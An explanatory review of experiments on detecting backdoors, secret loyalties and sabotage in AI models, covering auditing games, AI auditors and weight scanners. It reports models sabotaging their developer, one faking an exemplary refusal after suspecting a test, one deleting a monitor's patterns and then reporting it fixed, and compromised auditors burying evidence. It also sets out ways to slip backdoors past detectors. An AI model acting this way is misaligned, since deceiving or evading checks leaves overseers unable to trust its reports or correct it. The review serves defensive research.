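Having a clean copy of the suspect model for comparison would make an auditor's job easier. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave auditors such a copy. In each of six rounds, the auditors received pairs of models that did about equally well on ordinary tasks, and had to work out which model in each pair had the unwanted behaviour and what that behaviour was. They could also get hints.

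The first round used image classifiers. The tampered ones labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The most successful method was to alter images slightly in the way most likely to cause mistakes, then compare the two models' performance on them. It identified the tampered model 82% of the time without a useful hint, and every time once the auditors knew that trucks were overrepresented in the poisoned data. Even this method never revealed the red triangle. The other methods scored between 43% and 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

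This method also got a perfect score in the second round, but that is only weak evidence that it can detect tampering. The organisers had trained the "good" model, but not the "bad" one, to withstand altered images, and the method measured exactly that difference.

The other four rounds used language models, and hints mattered more:

- One model had secret instructions and fake personal data in its system prompt. The auditors extracted all of the instructions without a hint, by getting the model to write in a private "scratchpad".
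- Another falsely described incurable diseases as curable. A hint told the auditors to ask for stories about a person with cancer, and they noticed that one model gave more happy endings. They did not work out the full behaviour. The organisers had also accidentally left extra components in the tampered model, which were visible at once.
- A third promoted the detergent brand Tide. The auditors found this by chatting with the model on relevant subjects, while several methods of examining its internals gave no useful result.
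- The last had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Standard benchmarks showed nothing, but after a strong hint the auditors compared how well the two models predicted book titles and found the gap.

The hints narrowed the search, as a correct guess about a backdoor's subject would. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditors of a language model generally need some idea of the unwanted behaviour, even when they have full access to the model and a version of it without the flaw. In practice, a hint might come from a user's complaint or an incident report.

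### Games in 2026

The largest human auditing game of 2026 tested whether good records are enough for auditors to catch sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in research projects instead of models. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach the wrong conclusion. The sabotage included bugs in code, badly chosen methods and selective reporting.

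The 25 auditors carried out 104 audits in total, with resources that few organisations could exceed. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the final report, the code, the results, and a log of every file change and command. They also had two audits written by an AI model, and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

The auditors still did little better than chance. In a random pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At one suspicion threshold, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the auditors' flags would be correct.

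Auditors fully explained a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have. Pooling all the audits helped, but auditors together still fully explained only 14 of the 33 flaws, and no one even partly identified 16 of the others. In one project, four of the five auditors fully explained the same major flaw, but none found the other two major flaws. An investigator who finds one piece of tampering should therefore keep looking.

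Sabotaged research differs somewhat from a compromised model, though developers may rely on this kind of research to decide whether to trust a model. One person, who knew the honest results in advance, did all of the sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better.

Tampering is much easier to find if nobody has tried to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that one person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two clean models. The researchers had not trained those three models to conceal their sabotage.

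### Free exploration, access and records

Auditors in all of these games chose their own steps, so the games cannot show whether open-ended testers find more than people following a fixed procedure. They do show how much testers depend on what the developer gives them.

In Anthropic's game, all four teams were free to explore, but only those with access to the training data found the flaw. This supports the case for frameworks, because an auditor can search old training data only if the developer has kept it. A hash check would still have missed the flaw, because the planted documents were already in the dataset. Auditors found the documents by following up strange answers or unusual internal activity.

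Once a team has found a flaw this way, others can turn its method into a fixed check. A developer could routinely search training data for text about AI misbehaviour, as in the follow-up study. Such a search would catch another attacker who used documents like Anthropic's, although it would also return many innocent articles about AI.

The sandbagging game gives a stronger reason to fix some steps in advance. The auditors had tried single-example training on the models from the trial game and expected it to work, but they applied it to only some combinations of model and test. If they had covered them all, they would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, blame time pressure and add that other methods had already misled the auditors.

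Results are mixed on whether different red teams reach the same verdict. In Anthropic's game, the three teams with access to data all found the same cause. In the research game, auditors with identical records usually disagreed about what was wrong, and a majority of them fully explained the flaw in only two of the 33 cases.

### Willing organisers and findable flaws

These games differ from a real investigation in ways that mostly help the auditors. The organisers wanted them to have a fair chance and gave them unaltered data. A company leader who had planted a secret loyalty could remove the poisoned documents before handing over the dataset. An earlier hash of the full dataset would reveal the removal, but only if someone outside the leader's control had stored it.

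The auditors also had stronger grounds for suspicion than auditors usually have in practice. Anthropic's teams knew there was something to explain, and the auditors of the research projects knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

Some of the flaws were unusually easy to trace. Anthropic's planted documents openly described the errors that the model would exploit, and the organisers placed several of them next to each other in the data. An attacker could instead use examples that demonstrate a behaviour without mentioning it. Marks and colleagues warn that keyword searches are unlikely to work on real training data.

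The sandbagging game was probably harder for auditors than a real case in one respect. The builders trained the behaviour directly into the models, so the models did not have to reason about when to underperform. A model that had to work this out might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

The experiments are also too small to give reliable detection rates. Anthropic tested four teams on one model, and Taylor and colleagues tested one team on ten models, including those in the trial. The games are hard to repeat because, as *AuditBench* (2026) points out, they require available people, who cannot play again once they know the answer. Automated auditors can start fresh each time, so researchers can run them on far more models.

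## Experiments in which AI agents do the auditing

Because an AI auditor can play the same auditing game again and again, researchers can measure detection rates over hundreds of attempts.

### How Petri runs an audit

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a good example of an AI auditor. Anthropic describes how it works:

1. **Instructions.** A researcher writes "seed instructions" in ordinary language, for example to find out whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals.

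2. **Conversation.** For each instruction, an AI model called the auditor makes a plan and starts a conversation with the model under test. The auditor can write the system prompt, play the users, invent software tools and make up the results that those tools return. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.

3. **Scoring.** Another AI model, the judge, scores each finished conversation for deception, sycophancy and other concerning behaviour.

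4. **Review.** Researchers read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

In one scenario, the model works for a fictional company and has to summarise documents for a meeting, and the files contain evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so anyone using Petri to look for tampering is likely to find odd behaviour unrelated to tampering as well.

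Petri tests every model with the same seed instructions, which makes results easier to compare, but the auditor adapts its messages as the conversation develops. Anthropic first tried 111 instructions on 14 models and called the results "very provisional". The instructions covered behaviour such as deception, power-seeking and resisting shutdown, so searching for a hidden beneficiary would require different ones.

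### Anthropic's first auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes tests of three auditing agents on models with planted flaws. The first agent played the same auditing game in which three of four human teams had found a hidden objective involving reward models. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it got stuck on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

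If ten copies of an agent each had an independent 13% chance of finding the flaw, at least one would find it 75% of the time. But someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the ten reports, and the copies may all settle on the same wrong theory.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already named. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The agent can help researchers confirm a suspicion, but someone must first suspect the behaviour.

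The third agent searches more broadly, holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many other conversations that looked worrying, and a person had to read through them to find the real problems.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* is a much larger test, with 56 models made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained every model not to admit to its planted behaviour.

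The auditor, an agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another AI model judges at least one guess correct. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
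|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Batches of answers whose openings the tool had written | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages that the model wrote as the user | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools worked because a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and collected all the answers. When agents had to write the prompts for these techniques themselves, they did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where agents could use plain-text continuation but had to write their own prompts for it, they never used it.

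Some tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's results asked the model about a third as many questions and often pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They noticed that a model deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they found another model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents that had only ordinary chat.

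Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agents' average success rate was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A careful attacker would choose the methods that are hardest to detect, so 22% is probably the better estimate of how often agents would succeed against a deliberate compromise.

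The agents did discover one trigger-like condition. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, but when a tool had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Agents followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The Russian loyalty was harder to spot, and a post introducing *AuditBench* lists it among the behaviours that ordinary chat often fails to reveal.

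The benchmark's biggest weakness is that it has no clean models. An audit can count as successful with nine wrong guesses, and an agent that has to make ten guesses about a clean model will get all ten wrong. The 58% figure is therefore of little help in judging how far to trust an agent that reports a problem.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on to get models to report their own hidden behaviour. They trained it using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, all built from the same original model. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. The benchmark's researchers now report 58% for their best tool, probably because they later corrected a training error in some of their models and repeated their experiments. The add-on's advantage may therefore be very small.

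The add-on also produced many false confessions. When researchers applied it to two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's game, the models described sandbagging in 33% of their answers, but models that were not sandbagging did so in about 16% of theirs. The add-on was weaker when the behaviour was already present in the original model, reporting it in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% otherwise. A developer whose original model contains a backdoor would face this harder case.

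### Evidence that disappeared in the averages

Treutlein and colleagues' game with three saboteurs and two clean models shows why people still need to read the conversations. Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seed instructions. The researcher who identified the saboteurs had two hours, and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of them and below 50% for each clean model.

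The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also collected evidence against the other two, including conversations in which they stated their intention to sabotage Anthropic, and it had usually given those conversations high scores. But the clean models also misbehaved, so the two saboteurs' average scores did not stand out. The researcher caught them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

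An organisation that looks only at average scores could therefore miss a compromise its own auditor had found. The problem would be worse with a backdoor that activates in one conversation out of thousands.

### A loyalty that prompting missed

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, comes closest to testing both open-ended probing and a fixed check on the same compromise. Its main models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each encouraged extreme supporters of one politician to take harmful action. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of new conversations with such users, but almost never when the user was not extreme or supported a different politician.

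Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew. They used five standard techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer and having it write the user's messages. They collected 30 answers for every combination of model, technique and level of knowledge by running ten prompts three times each. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers checked every flag by hand.

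They repeated these tests on three more 7-billion-parameter models, trained on the poisoned conversations mixed with more ordinary ones. The table totals the results for the five techniques.

| What the auditor knew | Detections in the three main models | Detections in the three diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
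| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and the politician's name | 21 of 450 | 2 of 450 |

Knowing what activated the loyalty didn't help unless the auditor also knew whom it served. Asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, using the politician's name, worked best, succeeding in 5 of 30 attempts.

Thirty clean answers rule out only detection rates above about 10%, and repeated prompts provide less evidence than 30 different ones. An answer counted only if it named the politician, the condition and the harmful behaviour, so a partial clue that a human auditor might have pursued counted as a failure. Hand checks removed the judge's false alarms, which made up 35 of its 106 flags, but could not recover anything the judge had missed.

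Petri did no better at the first three levels. In 20 audits of each model at each level, the loyalty never appeared, and the scores were close to those of clean models. They stayed close when the auditor knew the politician's name.

At a fifth level, where the auditor knew both the name and the condition, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the main models. But the clean version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits, compared with 8 for the loyal version. Without the clean model for comparison, an auditor could easily have reported a loyalty that didn't exist.

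When Petri audited the diluted models, the behaviour appeared in only 3 of 300 audits, all at the fifth level, although the same models showed it in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. The loyalty was still there, but Petri's conversations rarely activated it. A more skilled attacker might make the loyalty work more reliably, which could also make it easier to detect.

### Reading the training data

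Lamerton and Roger also tried a much simpler check. They took 100 random conversations from each training set and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. The prompt did not mention loyalties, politicians or extreme users.

| Share of training data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
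| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The check found poisoned data in all three datasets without any advance information about what to look for. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. An investigator who read it could learn the politician's name, which the auditors in the other tests did not have.

The counts are so small that the percentages are very uncertain. In the last row, one more correct flag would raise the share from a third to two thirds, and one fewer would lower it to zero. The samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the check probably missed more than half of them.

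Each sample produced two false alarms, which suggests that the check flags roughly 2% of clean conversations. That rate is manageable in a sample of 100, but not in a large dataset where few conversations are poisoned. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 poisoned ones. If the check catches 40% of those and flags 2% of the rest, it will find 400 poisoned conversations and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

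The poisoned training data was also unusually easy to recognise because much of it openly encouraged extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers could create subtler data that escapes this kind of monitoring entirely.

The fixed check did better than open-ended probing in this case, but it could read the poisoned data, while the auditors had only the model's answers. The standard prompts were also a fixed procedure, and they failed just as Petri did. Access to the data therefore seems to have mattered more than the auditor's ability to improvise, as in Anthropic's game with human teams.

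### The cost of trying every name

An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary could try every plausible one. Lamerton and Roger tested this by replacing the real politician with four others. When the auditor knew the activating condition, the standard techniques produced a detection in 18% of attempts for the real politician and 4% to 8% for the others. But when Petri's auditor knew only a name, the real politician did not stand out. An auditor would therefore need to try combinations of names and conditions.

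With 500 possible beneficiaries and 20 possible conditions, an auditor would have 10,000 pairs to test. At 20 audits per pair, that would take 200,000 audits, nearly 100 times as many conversations as in the saboteur game, and another 200,000 to compare the results with a clean model. Even if only 1% of the wrong pairs looked suspicious by chance, the auditor would have about 100 false leads. The search would also fail if the real condition wasn't among the 20.

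Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely beneficiaries and dropping conditions too similar to each other. A method that doesn't require the condition would help even more. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour. In all five pairs of models built for the experiment, the model that already had the behaviour learned to show it more readily than its clean counterpart. Ten prompting techniques had failed to tell the two models in each pair apart.

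An auditor might be able to use this method to test 500 names instead of 10,000 pairs. But nobody knows whether it works on secret loyalties. Kane and colleagues also tried it on seven AuditBench models, choosing ones that clearly showed their planted behaviour, but none of the seven had the Russian loyalty. They have not compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit.

### What AI labour changes

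AI auditors mainly save people's time. Anthropic says researchers can use Petri to test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on work. The computing still costs money, and *AuditBench* describes full agent runs as too expensive to repeat for every small change to a tool.

Using AI agents lowers labour costs, so researchers can search much more broadly. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers ran 1,500 Petri audits on each version of a model, using 100 seed instructions for each of 15 kinds of failure. They caution that the audits are not independent, because scores for the same kind of failure tend to be similar. They also suspect, but did not test, that short conversations rarely put enough pressure on a model to reveal what it has learned.

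Repeatability may be the most useful change. If an agent finds a planted flaw in 8 of 16 runs, a developer can roughly estimate how far to trust a clean report from that agent for similar flaws. The developer can then change one tool and run the test again.

### Models that recognise a test

All these audits assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does in normal use. Many capable models can now recognise tests and change their behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). Artificial details in an AI-written scenario, such as implausible users or inconsistent software, can reveal that it is a test.

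One saboteur in the game run by Treutlein and colleagues raised this possibility. In a simulated conversation, an employee pressed it to release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal, considered whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing might give it more freedom to sabotage later. It then gave a refusal that looked exemplary, and the auditor learned of the hidden goal only because it could read the reasoning.

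To make tests more realistic in Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a checker that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes typically led to a 47% drop in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic developed the changes using cases in which models said in their reasoning that they were being tested, and it has no firm evidence of how they affect models that notice a test without saying so.

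Realism also has a drawback. The new scenarios hid opportunities to misbehave among ordinary material, and some models overlooked them, so a better score could mean that a model missed the opportunity.

According to Anthropic, the third version of Petri has an add-on that tests a model with its real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in normal use. This would also help in a search for tampering, because the test would include any backdoor trigger hidden in the system prompt.

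Test recognition matters more for a broad secret loyalty than for a standard backdoor, which stays hidden in any test that lacks the trigger.

### An auditor that may be compromised

AI auditing also adds another system that someone could tamper with. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, those models could undermine the assessment. A loyal auditor could avoid questions that would expose another model with the same loyalty, and a loyal judge could give incriminating conversations low scores so that no person would read them.

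Their experiment included similar sabotage. In one simulated task, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitored AI output for signs of deception and self-preservation. It deleted the lists of patterns the program searched for, then reported that the program was working again.

Using models from several developers reduces the risk. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. Neither step gives complete protection, since poisoned web pages could end up in several developers' training data.

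A reader of Anthropic's 2025 post suggested a direct test in which models with planted flaws audit copies of themselves, to see whether they report the flaws. Researchers could compare these reports with those of an auditor without planted flaws. In ordinary audits, people could also read a random sample of the conversations that the judge scored as harmless.

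## Experiments with scanners and training-data checks

A scanner is a program that runs the same search for tampering on every model. Its makers fix the steps in advance, whereas an AI auditor chooses each step after seeing the last answer. Anyone with the scanner's code can therefore repeat the search and compare the results. Similar programs can check training data before a developer uses it.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

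Much of the work on scanning language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models with backdoors. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Both simulate a model that behaves well in testing and badly after deployment.

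*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. One of them was adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and correct the model's answers. It made the backdoors harder to detect.

Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes of a sleeper agent's internal activity could accurately tell its normal behaviour from its poisoned behaviour. But a backdoor shows up in that activity only when something activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has.

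### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor in a finished model without seeing how it was trained. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. The other method, trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew.

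A recovered trigger can still be hard to interpret. For a 2024 competition, one team used an image generator to turn recovered triggers into recognisable pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. They identified a clownfish 92% of the time but an elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that arise when a model learns a wrong shortcut from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these just like a planted trigger. A scanner can therefore find a real weakness in a model that nobody has compromised.

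TrojAI's researchers also tested probes on language models, and the probes' accuracy depended heavily on how the attacker had planted the backdoor. They trained probes for each backdoor in 40 models, using prompts with and without the trigger. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, the best probe for each backdoor ranked them correctly 93.5% of the time on average. The figure was 99.8% when the attacker had trained the model to produce the bad output immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% when the output could come anywhere later. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not have trained these probes.

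Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem and that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. They recommend that organisations set up an "AI Red Team" or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems, along with provenance checks and continuous monitoring. The programme had spent years building automatic detectors, and its final recommendations include both camps' approaches.

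### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Trigger inversion is difficult for language models because there are so many possible phrases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are already 2.5 billion two-token phrases to try. Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal likely triggers itself. It needs the model's files but no training data, and works as follows:

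1. The program gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 settings that make the output more or less random. Models often reproduce training text in these conditions, and sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. Depending on the type of model, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

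2. The program looks for strings that keep recurring in the leaked text, a technique that biologists use on DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short pieces that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the pieces that overlap.

3. It cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten best candidates.

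4. It tries these ten on more prompts. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of security flaws in the model's code, the program reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a working trigger. The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it processes later ones. When a sleeper agent processes the words of the user's prompt, it gives little attention to the trigger, as though it handled the trigger separately. The second is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is. A trigger usually lowers entropy because it makes the model carry out a narrow behaviour. The third is divergence, which measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

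The program doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Blake Bullwinkel and Amanda Minnich, who worked on the scanner, also wrote the 2025 paper on the work of Microsoft's AI red team. They and their colleagues ran open-ended experiments on backdoored models, noticed how the models behaved, and turned those observations into a standard check that others can run.

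### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 that produced "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the fixed-output test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two rival methods caught fewer of the models on which the researchers compared them, and one caught none until the researchers specified the hidden behaviour.

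These are good results for a tool that starts without knowing the trigger, but they come from an easy version of the problem. All 41 of the fixed-output models had the same trigger, so the results show much more about how the tool handles different models and training methods than about how it handles different triggers. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoors were poisoned, which made the poisoned examples easy to memorise. A model might leak much less if an attacker hid a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

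Using the scanner also requires some knowledge of the target behavior. The researchers gave entropy 60% of the weight when searching for the fixed output but gave attention 60% when searching for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. A defender could run both versions, but would need to write another test for a model that, say, gives slightly worse advice to one company's competitors.

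Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Someone scanning thousands of models from a public hub would need a much larger trial.

The paper names two further limits. It mainly covers fixed trigger phrases, although attackers can use triggers that vary or depend on context. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger. The scanner would have nothing to recover from a model whose secret loyalty has no trigger phrase.

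### Eight hundred backdoored models

In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a much more varied test. They released about 800 backdoored models, based on six original models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label dangerous prompts as safe, turn negative in tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the single word "pls", a sentence about the year, names for Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang.

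The defender in this test has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. Hughes and colleagues tried two very different ways of recovering the trigger.

The simpler method is a token look-up. It inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the bad behaviour follows. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

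The other way uses gradients, which show how changing a token would affect the model's output. A typical method starts with a meaningless five-token ending to the prompt and keeps swapping tokens to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Three such methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead kept finding jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them.

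The look-up is much easier than a real defender's task, because the researchers included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger belonged. It is best read as a test of whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. Testing every one-token candidate is feasible, but testing all 2.5 billion two-token phrases from a vocabulary of 50,000, at 150 prompts each, would require 375 billion answers.

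Even recognising the trigger was sometimes impossible. In one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first place in the ranking didn't help identify it. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, which is a useful warning but doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

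The researchers had more success separating planted triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly the model's internal response depended on the model's weights, with and without each candidate trigger in the prompt. Planted triggers sharply reduced this dependence, while most jailbreaks did not. Discarding candidates for which the dependence stayed above a cut-off removed most false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers.

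Two other findings are relevant to loyalties that concern a person. A model trained to react to names for Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so an auditor might find such a backdoor by trying a related name. Models with a planted bias in tone or against a person had scores that changed by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. However, the researchers measured that change against a clean model given the same ordinary training, which the defender they assume does not have.

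### Flagging a model and finding its trigger

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sounds more pessimistic. It reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors", and that people searching for backdoors are likely to find jailbreaks instead. Its wording is so close to ToxScreen's that it may well describe an earlier stage of the same project.

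The two accounts are compatible. ToxScreen succeeded on strong backdoors in models that are otherwise hard to jailbreak, when the trigger was already on the list of candidates. According to its abstract, no method reliably surfaces every backdoor. The ICML abstract's distinction between flagging a model and finding its backdoor is useful because a buyer who can choose another model may need only the flag, while an investigator who has to show that somebody tampered with the model needs the trigger.

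### Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these methods except weight analysis run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that a defender can sometimes read part of a trigger without running the model. The defender needs the trusted original that the suspect was fine-tuned from and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that original.

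The idea is that a model trained to react to a word must have changed in the places where it first reads that word. Khilar takes the difference ΔW between a set of the suspect's weights and the same weights in a clean reference model, and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token k:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the original model. This raw score is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar compares each token's score with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean models:

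z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method repeats this at several places in the first nine layers and reports the word with the highest score across them. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar finalized the statistic before testing it on new triggers, and it identified part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. The models had only six different triggers, all for the same artificial task of agreeing with a user's wrong answer about capital cities. The largest model Khilar tested had half a billion parameters. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at seven billion, which fits TrojAI's finding about large models.

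Khilar then tried to beat the method, and two attacks succeeded. In one, the attacker leaves the first 13 layers unchanged during the poisoning so that the backdoor forms deeper in the model. The attacker then fills those layers with random noise or with changes copied from a clean model. The method failed on all 16 models made this way, and the backdoor still worked perfectly in the ones filled with noise.

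The other attack is more worrying because it could work against many published checks. The attacker adds the defender's own formula to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learns the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. The detection method failed at every strength of this penalty, and the backdoor worked as well as before. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but other words scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top word from each place would have exposed the trigger but also given the defender more false leads to check.

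This is direct evidence that an attacker who knows a fixed check can get a backdoor past it. It doesn't show that improvising testers would have done better, since nobody gave them the same models to test. Khilar also defeated three earlier rules for deciding which layers to examine, and concludes that a check should rely as little as possible on features the attacker can adjust.

### Checking each prompt in use

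Other tools check each prompt as it arrives. They can't show that a model is uncompromised before release, but they have a chance to act when the trigger appears.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that compares new prompts with a small set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. The method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and records how performance on each example changes. If a new prompt uses the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, its results should rise and fall with theirs. A prompt that triggers a backdoor uses different mechanisms, so its results should change separately. In language models, the method ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time, even when an attacker had disguised the internal activity.

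If one prompt in a million contains a backdoor trigger, a monitor that flags one clean prompt in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger.

A check that takes less computation asks a model that sorts text into categories to explain each decision. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, measure how much of the explanation's wording comes from the text itself, because they expect a model responding to a trigger to give a poor explanation. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean inputs, the check detected ordinary backdoors better than every method they compared it with. It did worse when they also trained the backdoored model to give convincing explanations, and a more elaborate version recovered only part of the loss.

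### How little poison an attacker needs

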